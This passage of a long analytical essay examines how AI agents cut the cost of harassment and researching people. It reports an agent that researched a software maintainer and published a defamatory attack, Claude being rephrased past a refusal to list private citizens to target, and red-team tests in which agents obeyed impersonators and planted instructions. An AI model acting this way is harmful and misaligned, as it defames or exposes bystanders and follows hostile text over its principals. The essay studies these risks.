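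*LLM Harms* (2025) describes a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that posted propaganda written with ChatGPT and promoted one another's messages. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) reports growing evidence that language models power malicious bots. It also discusses people who expose these bots by manipulating the underlying model, which suggests that fake crowds are still vulnerable in a way that real crowds are not.

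But most of this is propaganda, and governments could already pay people to write it. Hinduja's argument matters most for ordinary people who would harass someone if it took less work, and there is little published evidence about them. The Twitch raids show that a few motivated people will attack on a large scale once they have the tools, but not how many others would if the tools took no skill.

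In a public post on 14 November 2026, J. Nathan Matias, who studies online communities, asked for examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation, and whether anyone was collecting such cases. Matias (2026) linked to the matplotlib volunteer's account of an agent's attack and predicted that both deliberate and unintentional harassment would become more common. A specialist would probably have known of a well-established collection, so there most likely wasn't one yet.

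The post gives much less evidence of how often such harassment happens. Targets usually can't tell whether an agent wrote a message, and attackers have good reason to hide it. It is also possible that few people had tried it. AI companies could help show how common it is by publishing how often users ask an agent to harass a private individual and how often the agent complies.

### Treating abuse like spam

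PEN America and Consumer Reports propose that platforms handle abuse roughly as email providers handle spam, an idea the technology journalist Sarah Jeong explored in a 2015 book. A filter would check everything that reaches a user and move likely abuse into a private quarantine. The user could look through it, report or block the senders, ask a trusted friend to do so, or ignore it. Other people would still see the messages, so a mistake by the filter would hide a harmless remark from only one reader.

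Parts of the system already exist. Reddit told PEN America that 72% of its largest communities used its harassment filter and 95% used a similar one for messages to moderators. Twitch said that 80% of channels used its automatic moderation tools, up from 20% in 2022. These are the companies' own figures, and they measure adoption, not time saved. No major platform offered every user a single place to review everything its filters had caught. Two independent tools for Twitter users, Block Party and TRFilter, stopped working as designed after Twitter changed its terms for connecting outside software.

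PEN America raises most of the objections itself. Volume is a good sign of spam but a poor sign of abuse. People also disagree about what counts as abuse, and in one study participants differed over the toxicity of 85% of the comments they rated. Some abuse looks harmless out of context, such as pictures of empty egg cartons that trolls send to women journalists to mock them for not having children. Filters also make biased mistakes. An early Google model rated "I am a gay man" as toxic because so much of its training text used "gay" as an insult.

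Language models have reduced some of these problems, particularly when they can read the whole conversation. PEN America warned that the models were still weaker in less widely used languages and expensive to run, though prices have fallen since. Fake accounts run by one operator may also share internet addresses or sign-up dates, which a filter can detect.

Even a perfect filter would not prevent all harm. Yoel Roth, a former head of trust and safety at Twitter, distinguishes abuse that hurts only if the target sees it from abuse that does damage anyway. Quarantine works well against a private insult, but it does nothing about a published home address and may keep the target from learning that the address is out. Someone still has to look through the quarantined messages, at least to check for threats. PEN America recognizes that this puts work on the target, and wants platforms to keep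 removing abuse themselves.

Quarantine would keep the campaign's messages out of the newsletter editor's inbox, but the emails to the editor's employer would still get through.

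## Tests of how cheaply a person can be researched

Anyone who wants to complain to the newsletter editor's employer first has to find out who the employer is. Research was the first step in the history society member's revenge, and was guessed to take 3 to 10 hours. Several studies have now measured how well AI does this kind of work and what it costs.

### Public facts that are hard to find

The phrase "practical obscurity" comes from a 1989 US Supreme Court case, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. A journalist and a press association had asked the FBI for the criminal record of a man whose family company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The Court let the FBI withhold the record, even though much of what such records contain, including arrests and convictions, is public somewhere. The justices saw a "vast difference"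 between papers that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerized summary held in one place.

The ruling covered files held by the federal government, and anyone willing to visit the courthouses could still look up the records there. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger have since argued, for instance in *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* (2015), that obscurity deserves wider protection. They say people reasonably rely on information about them being hard to find or understand, even when it isn't secret. But obscurity hides a landlord's history of keeping tenants' deposits as well as a tenant's old embarrassments.

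### What it cost to follow one person

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) starts from *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about police who had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito joked that doing this in the eighteenth century would have taken a very tiny constable hidden in the suspect's coach. He wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". His opinion gave no figures, so the paper estimates the price of surveillance, assuming that an FBI agent costs $50 an hour.

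| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars following in secret | $275 | $184,800 |
| Five agents following on foot | $250 | $168,000 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the cheapest carrier | $0.04 | $30 |

The estimates leave out equipment and the time agents spend studying the results. Nearly all the savings come from labour. A beeper still needs two agents on duty around the clock, while a GPS device needs four hours of agents' time to fit and remove, plus a $40 monthly fee.

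Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule of thumb that police violate a reasonable expectation of privacy if they use a new technique that costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. Beepers pass this test because they cost 38% as much as tailing a suspect with five cars. GPS fails because it costs about 1/295 as much as a beeper. These results match the Supreme Court cases. The Court allowed police to use beepers on public roads in the 1980s, and five justices objected to long-term GPS tracking in *Jones*. The match only weakly supports the rule, since Bankston and Soltani worked backwards from those cases. They also admit that drawing the line at ten is somewhat arbitrary.

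The rule also concerns only the government, because the Fourth Amendment limits searches by the state and does not stop a member of a history society from looking up an editor. A tenfold fall in cost is still a useful yardstick for judging when a practical protection has largely gone.

### Background research on a named person

One of the few timed comparisons is a study of phishing, emails that trick people into clicking a harmful link. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 volunteers for *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. An AI tool compiled profiles of 51 of them from public web pages, then wrote each one a tailored email. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. In 8% the tool found the right person but learned little, and in 4% it described somebody else. About 54% of recipients clicked the link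 in the fully automated emails, the same share as for an email written by human experts.

The researchers took 23 minutes per person to compile four profiles by hand, plus ten minutes to write each email. The automated process did both for about four cents per person. At Bankston and Soltani's rate of $50 an hour, the human work would cost $28, or 700 times as much, and even at $10 an hour it would cost 140 times as much. The four-cent figure doesn't include the work of building the tool, and the volunteers had already supplied their university and field, which made them easier to find.

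The tool usually stopped after reading two to five sources, so it found information about someone's work, interests and colleagues rather than their old quarrels. Saving 23 minutes hardly matters to a member who wants to harm one editor, but it matters much more to someone with hundreds of targets. Saving time could also matter to someone who wants slower research done, such as searching fifteen years of forum posts for something embarrassing, but the study did not time that.

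### Finding the person behind an account

Research is harder when the target writes under a pseudonym. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarized what each user had written, removed names and links, and gave the summary to an agent that could search the web. The agent named the right person in 226 cases (67%) and the wrong one in 25. In most of the rest, it gave no answer.

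Each search cost between $1 and $4, so each correct identification cost between $1.50 and $6. Lermen and colleagues estimate that the same work could take a dedicated human investigator hours. At the FBI wage, even 48 minutes of that work would cost ten times as much as the most expensive AI search.

Someone with a grudge often knows the target's name and wants to find what they have written under another one. Lermen and colleagues tested this too, matching 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With a threshold strict enough that 99% of the matches were right, their method found 45% of the accounts it was looking for. An older statistical method found 0.1%.

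People who write more are easier to identify. Another test matched users across Reddit communities using only the films they discussed. At a threshold where 90% of matches were right, the method identified 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

In those matching tests, every target had an account to find. The member of the history society doesn't know whether the editor has one. Let π be the share of targets who have a hidden account. Among those people, let t be the share whose account the search finds and w the share for whom it picks the wrong account. Let f be the share of people without an account who get one attributed to them anyway. The share of attributions that are correct is then

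πt / (πt + πw + (1 − π)f).

Suppose a search finds the right account for 50% of people who have a hidden one, names a wrong account for another 5% of them, and names an account for 5% of people who have none. If everyone has a hidden account, 91% of attributions are correct. That falls to 50% if one person in ten has one, and to 9% if one in a hundred does. An angry searcher may believe the first result, but a careful one can demand stronger evidence. From a test on Reddit profiles, Lermen and colleagues estimated that their method could still find about 9% of the accounts that existed, with 90% of its attributions correct, even if only one target in 10,000 had an account to find.

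Newer models need little time. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested 15 model set-ups on 822 invented interviews, which a language model had written using facts about real people. The best five set-ups named the right person in 47 to 48% of interviews and took between 41 seconds and about four minutes on average. Two of the five used models that anyone can download, so no company can withdraw them. Three downloadable models also identified 15 to 28% of the people from training alone, without searching the web.

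Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that agents sometimes identified people during harmless tasks, without being asked to. A committee member who asked an agent to summarize anonymous complaints could therefore learn who wrote them. When Ko and colleagues asked agents to identify people from very sparse data in a well-known set of anonymous Netflix ratings, the agents recovered 79% of the identities, compared with 56% for an older method.

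### Easier targets than most people

These success rates overstate how often members of the general public could be identified, because researchers need targets whose identities they can check. The Hacker News users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and the people behind Wen and Li's interviews had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. Wen and Li also examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published in anonymized form. Repeated searches consistently produced the same name for only 43 of them (3.4%). Wen and Li used a smaller model for most of this work, which may explain part of the gap, but many of the interviewees had probably also left less information about themselves online.

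Occupation makes a large difference to how often people are identified. In the invented interviews, the set-ups on average confidently and correctly identified about half of the professors but only 6% of the actors. A professor's employer, subject and publications together usually identify one person, while many actors appear in the same film. An editor whose name is printed in every newsletter is already identified, but there may be little else to find about them.

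### Naming the wrong person

Wen and Li let each model suggest several names per interview and counted the answer as correct if one of them was right. For the six strongest set-ups, only 18 to 45% of all suggested names were correct, but 89 to 97% of the names the model marked as high-confidence were correct. A user can therefore avoid most errors by paying attention to a good model's stated confidence. This doesn't work with every model, as only 44% of one model's high-confidence names were correct.

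Repeating the search is another useful check, because a single search can't show whether a name comes up consistently. Wen and Li ran repeated direct searches on 72 of the real interviews that had pointed to a named individual, and in 30 of them the name didn't come up consistently enough to count as verified.

Errors add up when searching takes little effort. At the rate Lermen and colleagues measured, an agent that tried to identify 1,000 forum users would name the wrong person for about 74 of them. If the searcher published those names (doxing), about 74 people could face abuse for something a stranger wrote. They would also have trouble clearing themselves, since it is hard to prove that an account isn't yours.

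The deanonymization tests measured only whether an agent found the right person. An agent told to find something discreditable about that person could still give an unfair account in which every sentence is true, for example by quoting a cruel joke from ten years ago and omitting the apology that followed.

### When models refuse

Most of the models that Heiding and colleagues tested refused to write something explicitly called a phishing email, but none refused to research the target. A request to look someone up is ordinary and usually doesn't reveal the user's purpose.

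Wen and Li tested what happens when a model is told not to identify anyone. They used 143 interviews whose subjects at least one set-up had previously identified. The instruction reduced the average success rate from 75% to 22%. Two set-ups stopped giving correct names, while one older model gave slightly more than before. Among the answers that withheld a name, 58% still described the person's job, employer or other distinguishing details, which might be enough for the user to finish the search.

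Removing names from the text beforehand helped less. After software masked the names of people, places and organisations, at least one set-up still identified the person in 85% of the same interviews. Replacing personal details with plausible false ones cut average success to 34%, but people can hardly do that to everything they have posted.

Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block this kind of research, because much of it is summarizing and comparing text, which people ask for all the time. Stricter refusals would also turn away people with a good reason to ask.

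### Use against dissidents

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes accounts that the company banned between December 2025 and August 2026. People linked to governments had used several of them to research critics and minorities with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

In one case, operators aligned with the Chinese government compiled files on private citizens, Catholic cardinals, Tibetan and Taiwanese religious figures, and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The files recorded birth dates, immigration dates, social media accounts and anything that might serve as leverage. According to Anthropic, a single office now produces thousands of such investigations a month, a workload that once required many teams of analysts.

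Another China-aligned operator, who spoke no Arabic, used Claude to find and approach people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur soldiers there. The operator looked for people who were under financial strain or separated from their families, and noted who still had relatives in Xinjiang. The operator also planned to have many accounts report exiled Uyghur journalists to social media platforms. In Iran, a unit linked to the security services used Claude to analyse about 155,000 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts.

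Opponents of governments research individuals too. People whom Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, analysed almost 52,000 messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran.

Claude's refusals were inconsistent. It declined some of the most serious requests, such as help with covert interrogation. It refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but when the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance naming ten private citizens to target. Banning users also has limits. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards, and closing the account did not switch the system off because it runs on local models.

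Three researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that studies digital threats to civil society, responded in October with *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026). They called on leading AI companies to help curb such misuse by governments that target people abroad. The anoni.net community describes their argument in detail in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026). The researchers first point to the lower cost of watching exiles online, since AI can replace part of the labour of the linguists, trained analysts and software engineers this used to require. They want companies to look for users who combine monitoring people, locating them and profiling their weaknesses, instead of relying on keywords. They also recommend warning the affected communities, because the people under surveillance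 are often not customers of the AI company.

The researchers acknowledge that Anthropic could see only a short period of activity on its own service, and that its report does not show that the surveillance led to physical attacks. All the cases they discuss come from that report, so the commentary is not independent evidence of how common such surveillance is.

### Who would bother to look

Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper but was not changing whom governments target, according to TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. That makes sense for security services, which already had motives and staff. But an office that can produce thousands of files a month can also research many people it once considered too unimportant to justify a week of an analyst's time.

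It is less clear what private individuals will do. The researchers in these tests had already decided to search, so we can't infer from their results how many people with a mild grudge would do the same. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so we can learn little from them about ordinary users looking up a neighbour or a former partner. An agent did search the matplotlib volunteer's past before attacking them, but we can't tell from one case how often this happens.

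Easier searching could also start quarrels. People usually spend an evening researching someone only if they already have a grievance. If the research takes only a one-sentence request to an AI agent, a curious member might look up the new editor before submitting anything, find an old post that offends them, and interpret the eventual rejection with that post in mind.

### People with a good reason to look

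The journalist who asked for the FBI record in the *Reporters Committee* case was investigating alleged corruption, and having to search courthouses hinders such people too. An agent could help a reporter at a small newspaper find out who owns a company. Before signing a lease, a tenant could use one to check whether the landlord has repeatedly gone to court over deposits. The benefit could be considerable for people who can't afford an investigator, but no studies seem to have measured it.

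Landlords can use the same tools on tenants. If an agent described the wrong person in 4% of cases, as in Heiding and colleagues' test, a landlord who checked 25 applicants would on average confuse one of them with somebody else. That applicant may lose a home without learning why, whereas a tenant who is misled about a landlord can look for another flat. Journalists can treat a name as a lead and verify it before they publish, but an employer could use an agent to identify one of their pseudonymous sources.

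## Cases of AI agents acting in disputes

In February 2026, an AI agent looked up a real volunteer's record, wrote an attack on him, published it and posted a link where his colleagues would see it. This is much of what the member of the history society would like to do to the editor. Other agents have since taken part in disputes, and researchers have tested what agents do to bystanders when somebody tricks or pressures them.

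### A rejected code change

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts in Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. He wrote four blog posts titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, and the AI Incident Database (2026) reprints the first. Coding agents had been sending matplotlib so many poor submissions that the project began to require a human who understood each change.

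On 10 February, an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to speed up some calculations, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of *PR #31132*. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools and lets it work unattended. Shambaugh closed the request because the task was "intended for human contributors". He explains in his second post that he had set the task aside for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to do it. The maintainers later decided that the gain in speed was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

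The agent described what it did next in a log, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026). It looked up Shambaugh's past contributions, found at least seven similar improvements that the project had accepted, and accused him of hypocrisy. It published an attack of about 1,100 words on its blog and linked to it in a comment on the closed request. The first link was wrong, so it deleted the comment and posted another. By its own account, everything from the submission to the attack took two hours.

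In the attack, the agent said that Shambaugh felt threatened by AI and was protecting a "little fiefdom". It presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the web to argue that he was "better than this". It listed "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons in the log. Its planned next steps included watching whether Shambaugh "doubles down" and perhaps appealing to the other maintainers.

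The agent did not carry out a longer campaign. Longterm Wiki has a copy of an apology, dated the same day as the attack, that begins "I crossed a line". But the attack stayed online, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and called the agent a social experiment. In a statement quoted in The Shamblog's fourth post, the operator said they had told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software, blog about the work and manage its own reminders. They supervised it with "five to ten word replies", such as "you respond, dont ask me". When the agent reported that people disliked the attack, the operator replied, "you should act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally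 harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account went quiet.

### Who was responsible

Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave odds for each.

| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without direction or approval | 75% | It worked day and night, wrote faster than a person could, apologized and attacked nobody else |
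| The operator ordered the attack or approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, waited six days and could send instructions at any time |
| A person posed as an agent | 5% | Nothing like this had happened before, and people often pose as bots on Moltbook, a social network for agents |

Shambaugh based his case for the first explanation partly on the account's activity records. The Shamblog's third post reports that the account was active at regular intervals for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account. It is much weaker evidence about whether the operator ordered the attack, because a person can type a one-sentence instruction at any point in such a period and leave the agent running.

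Evidence that the operator gave no such order comes mostly from the operator and the agent, and neither is reliable. The operator even wrote "I did tell it what to say", probably meaning "did not". In one comment, the agent said both that its operator had given it guidance and that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh's odds are a careful judgement, but someone else could reasonably consider the second explanation much more likely.

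Several observers were more doubtful than Shambaugh that the agent had acted on its own. Before the operator came forward, 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* said there was no way of knowing whether it had. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its instructions. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* pointed to a template posted on the agent's blog before the attack, with blanks for a daily "key insight". The article concluded that somebody had probably directed the agent to write hyperbolic posts, so a careless person was to blame.

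Six other OpenClaw agents also showed little initiative when Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran them in a laboratory that same month. Their paper, *Agents of Chaos* (2026), reports that the agents rarely acted unprompted, even when told to, and kept asking for instructions. But Rathbun's operator says they had told the agent to schedule its own tasks and to stop asking.

The operator also shared the agent's "soul document", the plain-English file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". Its one firm rule was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". It didn't mention retaliation or use any of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file, and the operator claims not to know when some of the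 combative lines appeared. Shambaugh thinks the truth lies somewhere between the operator writing a combative file and the agent gradually making it more combative. Gizmodo's description of a careless person would fit the operator in most of that range.

Shambaugh argues that the exact explanation hardly matters to the target, but it does matter to the question of effort. If the operator ordered the attack, a person with a petty grievance got fifty hours of hostile work, or at least the first few hours of it, by writing one sentence. If nobody ordered it, there may have been no aggrieved person at all. The threshold model includes only grievances that people have, so it leaves out quarrels that an unsupervised agent can start without anyone wanting them.

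### What readers and reporters made of it

Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. The share among all readers could be quite different. He did not think the commenters who did so were foolish, because the attack was well constructed and checking every claim in it would have taken a lot of work.

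In the log, the agent complains that the project merged Shambaugh's 25% speed-up and closed "my 36% speedup". But in its own submission, the agent credits the 36% figure to benchmarks in the task description. Shambaugh had discovered the speed-up and run those benchmarks. The agent had written a script to check the change and found three places where it was safe. To notice this, a reader would have to open two more pages and compare them, and few people do that before taking sides in a stranger's argument.

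Then the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the incident with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. One of the article's two authors said he had been ill and rushing, and had mistaken ChatGPT's paraphrase of Shambaugh's blog for his actual words. The blog blocks AI tools, so Shambaugh suspects that ChatGPT made up the text because it couldn't read the page. The site withdrew the article and apologized, but a few readers took the correction to mean that the incident itself was untrue.

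A human reporter published the false quotations, which were sympathetic to Shambaugh but still gave him another false record to correct. He had already spent hours on the day of the attack writing a reply, while the operator had written only a few words. He calls himself unusually well prepared because he recognized the author as an agent, had removed his details from data brokers and had time to write. Someone who mistook the post for the work of an obsessive human might have feared for their safety.

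### The restraints that were missing

The history society member would need an estimated 6 to 16 hours to research the editor and write a damaging account. The agent finished its research and writing within two hours, and spent part of that time on the code. Its research was shallow, though, because programmers' work on public projects is already in a searchable database. An angry programmer could have looked up the same information and written 1,100 words in an evening.

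Few rejected programmers do this, however, and the delay probably helps to stop them. They might start the post, stop for a meal, and reread it the next morning. The agent apologized the same day, which is quick by human standards, but it had already published the post, and waiting an hour before posting would have done more good than the apology did.

Embarrassment, a separate restraint that often works alongside effort, was also missing. A programmer who attacks a maintainer normally does so from an account that future employers and collaborators will look at. The agent's account used a borrowed name and apparently a borrowed photograph, both of which one of Shambaugh's readers traced to Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who studied crustaceans and died in 1943. The operator has remained anonymous, so their own reputation has not suffered.

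The operator also did not have to read the attack before it was published, so they had no moment when conscience might have led them to stop it. By their own account, they followed the agent's work through the blog so that it would not have to message them.

### A blocked Wikipedia editor

A second case shows that this sort of dispute can occur even when an agent's operator is named. In early March 2026, the account TomWikiAssist began adding articles to Wikipedia. According to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026), its operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent. Volunteer editors identified the account as an agent and blocked it indefinitely for running automated scripts without approval.

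The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the agent filed a conduct complaint against human editors and wrote blog posts about its treatment. In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the I'm Being Censored Playbook After Getting Banned*, it admitted making large-scale edits without permission and called the block "Fair". It objected instead to the questioning. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes it as saying that editors "interrogated" it about whether it was real enough to have chosen its own topics.

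Jacobs said he might have suggested that the agent write about the episode, according to Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text*. A person who types a passing remark to an agent may honestly not know afterwards whether they started the quarrel, whereas someone who spends a weekend attacking another person remembers whether it was their idea.

In both cases some people retaliated against the agent. In one, the agent's posts describe an editor who tried to stop it with text designed to make Claude, its underlying model, refuse to continue. In the other, readers of Shambaugh's blog reported that people had filled Rathbun's pages with the same kind of text. This counter-punishment took seconds. Shambaugh found that chatbots often stopped partway when he asked them to research the incident, and those readers thought this was most likely a side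 effect of the planted text.

### A countertop business against Meta

The agents in these two cases were hobbyists' experiments, but *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta* (Koebler, 2026) describes a Meta consumer product used in a real business. Joe Thomas, who makes epoxy countertops in South Carolina, named his Muse agent "Baby Mia" after his granddaughter. The agent ran parts of the business and posted AI-generated videos to its Facebook pages. In early November, Meta's moderation system mistook the company's own agent for a hacker and disabled the accounts. Thomas advertised only through Facebook, and he says new enquiries stopped.

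"I've done nothing in this case, I've let her handle the whole case," Thomas told Koebler. The evidence supports much but not all of this claim.

| Step | Who took it | How we know |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the agent access to the Facebook pages | Thomas | Koebler's account |
| Wrote to journalists | The agent | Koebler received four of the emails, three of them in his spam folder |
| Arranged a call with Senator Tim Scott's office | The agent | The office's paperwork lists "Baby Mia" as a contact |
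| Authorized the senator's office to use his information | Thomas | A signed privacy release |
| Complained to regulators and other bodies | The agent | Koebler's account |
| Faxed the White House | The agent | Thomas's word |
| Prepared and filed the lawsuit | The agent, according to Thomas | The court has the suit, but that doesn't prove who filed it |
| Explained the case to a reporter by phone | Thomas | Koebler's interview |

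At least one step required Thomas himself, because a senator's staff need a constituent's permission before they can take up a case. He is also the plaintiff. An agent can write a complaint, but the claim for lost work is his, and he would have to prove it if Meta contests the suit.

Apart from the court, the agent approached at least 11 kinds of recipient, including lawyers, Thomas's representative in Congress, the Better Business Bureau, two federal regulators, the attorney general of California and the FBI. At three hours per complaint, the figure used earlier for complaints about the editor, Thomas would have needed 33 hours, most of a working week. He would probably have left out some recipients, such as the FBI, but the agent did not have to choose. It behaved much as the adapted version of Herley's model predicts for a sender whose time has almost no value.

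One approach apparently worked. After the senator's office became involved, a person at Meta contacted Thomas, and he soon had his accounts back. It is hard to begrudge him this, because Meta had locked him out by mistake and he could not have spent a week writing letters while his business was losing customers. But the other offices had to open, sort or answer messages about a locked Facebook page, even though they could mostly do nothing to help.

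The dispute continued after Thomas got what he had first wanted. The suit, filed in Oconee County on 16 November, alleges that he lost at least $25,000 worth of work and seeks $75,000. A person who had spent 33 hours getting a page restored might well have been glad to stop. With the agent doing the work, continuing took him little extra effort.

Koebler heard of the case only because the agent wrote to him. He had already reported that he was getting a flood of AI-written emails from people with minor technical problems, whose chatbots or agents had persuaded them to take their complaints to journalists. This is some evidence that agents help people at the stages before a formal claim, where Felstiner and colleagues thought most disputes end.

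### Getting at people through someone else's agent

In the cases so far, each agent acted for its operator or without clear orders. Shapira and colleagues tested how outsiders could turn an agent against other people. They gave six agents their own email accounts, file storage and access to Discord, a group chat service. Four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model anyone can download, and two used Claude Opus. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

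The test closest to a smear campaign came shortly after those two weeks. A researcher changed her display name to match that of the owner of an agent called Ash and opened a new private channel. She told Ash that a person with an invented name was trying to harm the owner and all Jews, and that it should warn everyone. Ash emailed its entire contact list and tried to publish a post on Moltbook, but failed only because of an unrelated suspension. Within minutes, recipients of the warning were asking the researcher about it.

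The trick depended on using a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the changed name. When a researcher tried the same change of name in a channel where the agent was already suspicious, the agent noticed that the account number was unchanged and refused.

Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord group, kept in an online document that he could keep editing. He later added a list of banned members with made-up offences, such as violence. When he asked Ash to enforce it, the agent removed people from the group, including one of the researchers. Ash at first refused about half of the instructions he planted in the document, but he reworded each of these until it complied.

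A person with a grudge could find someone else's agent more useful than their own. Suppose the secretary of the history society uses an agent to handle the society's email. The rejected member writes to the agent in the secretary's name, says that the editor has been stealing from the society, and asks it to warn the members. If the agent complies, every member receives the accusation from an address they trust. The rejected member needs no mailing list or allies, and the message appears to come from the secretary.

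Provocation also worked on the agent Ash, though Ash mostly harmed itself. It had named six researchers in a public post without asking them. One of them complained and rejected every remedy as inadequate. Ash agreed to delete names from its memory, then to leave the server, and told uninvolved users that it would no longer respond. It reversed this as soon as its owner told it to stay. A persistent complainant whom no remedy satisfies might get a great deal out of an organisation whose agent behaves like this.

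The agents also refused many requests. One would not forge the sender of an email, even though the researcher called it a harmless exercise. Another decoded a disguised message meant to spread false alarms among agents and declined to post it. More than 14 attempts to use fake authority tags and role-play to get forbidden technical content from an agent failed. Two agents rejected an email from someone claiming to be their real owner, but they checked the claim by asking the account that the email said had been stolen.

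Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out which failures were possible, so they did not estimate how often agents fail. They also ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent, and a stricter set-up would remove some of the weaknesses.

Two agents might carry on a feud without their users. In one experiment, researchers told two agents to answer each other's messages indefinitely. The agents kept going for about an hour, drifted into designing a system for working together, and then stopped on their own. This result is mildly encouraging, but the conversation was friendly from the start, and neither agent had instructions to defend anyone.

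### Gossip passed between bots

An attack can also spread when agents and chatbots repeat it to one another. The philosophers Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler argue this in a study described in the University of Exeter's *Feral AI gossip with the potential to spread damage and shame*. They say chatbots not only get facts wrong but also pass on rumours with a judgement attached, which makes the output a kind of gossip. Their example is Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter who wrote about an emotionally manipulative chatbot and later found other chatbots calling his work sensational and his ethics poor.

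Social norms moderate gossip among people. Someone who exaggerates too much gets a reputation for it, and listeners may object or defend the person being talked about. Krueger and Osler argue that nothing comparable moderates gossip between bots, so a story can grow more extreme as it passes from one bot to the next, with nobody watching. They also expect people to plant rumours with bots so that the bots will spread them.

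Human gossip takes effort because somebody has to bother repeating the rumour, and most people eventually lose interest in a newsletter editor's alleged misdeeds. A chatbot that finds the rumour on a web page can repeat it years later to anyone who asks. Shambaugh worried about this when he imagined a future employer asking ChatGPT to review his job application. Private people are probably more exposed than Roose because so little else about them is online. If the history society member put up one hostile page about the editor, it could be most of what a chatbot found.

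Krueger and Osler support their argument with examples, and the announcement reports no measurement of how far a rumour travels between bots or how much it changes. *Agents of Chaos* reports two small observations. In one, an agent noticed that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to a second agent and warned it about her, and the second agent announced that it would refuse her in future. The warning was accurate and sensible, at least about her behaviour in the test. In the other, an unrelated agent put Ash on an "arrests" list for stealing a password. Ash had been asked to keep the password secret, and had destroyed its own email set-up trying to do so. Two observations can't show whether accurate or false judgements are more common, but they confirm that agents pass judgements on to one another and that these can be false.

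### How often agents take part in disputes

An agent with ordinary instructions published a personal attack, and a consumer product pursued one man's complaint through a dozen channels and reached a senator's staff. Each of these well-documented cases proves that such behavior is possible, but they don't establish how common it is. If one in 10,000 of Muse's 10 million or more users had run a campaign like Thomas's, there would have been at least 1,000 such campaigns, and if one in a million had, about ten. One detailed news report is compatible with either figure, although Koebler's crowded inbox makes the lower one hard to believe for complaints in general.

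The known cases are also an unusual sample. Shambaugh recognized that he was dealing with an agent and had a blog where he could describe it. Wikipedia's editors discuss their disputes in public, and Thomas's agent wrote to a reporter. All three agents were open about being agents. Someone who used an agent against a former partner would have good reason to hide it, and the target might receive a series of unpleasant letters without knowing that an agent wrote them.

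Unless Rathbun's operator is lying, none of the three cases involves a person who used an agent to attack a private individual out of a grudge. In the closest example, an anonymous commenter on Shambaugh's blog says they closed a social media page after a stalker programmed 300 bots to insult them with personal details. There is no way to check the comment, and the bots may have been simple scripts. The commenter also says that the police were not equipped to help and the people running the websites did not care, which would also explain why such cases seldom reach anyone who counts them.

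## What can take the place of effort

Fees and deposits can deter retaliation as tedious work did, and waiting periods can replace the delay that the work caused. Identity checks and personal appearances restore some of what recipients could infer about a sender from the work, and limits per person again cap how many quarrels one person can pursue. Each of these measures also keeps out some people with good complaints, though often not the same people whom the work kept out.

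### Fees and refundable deposits

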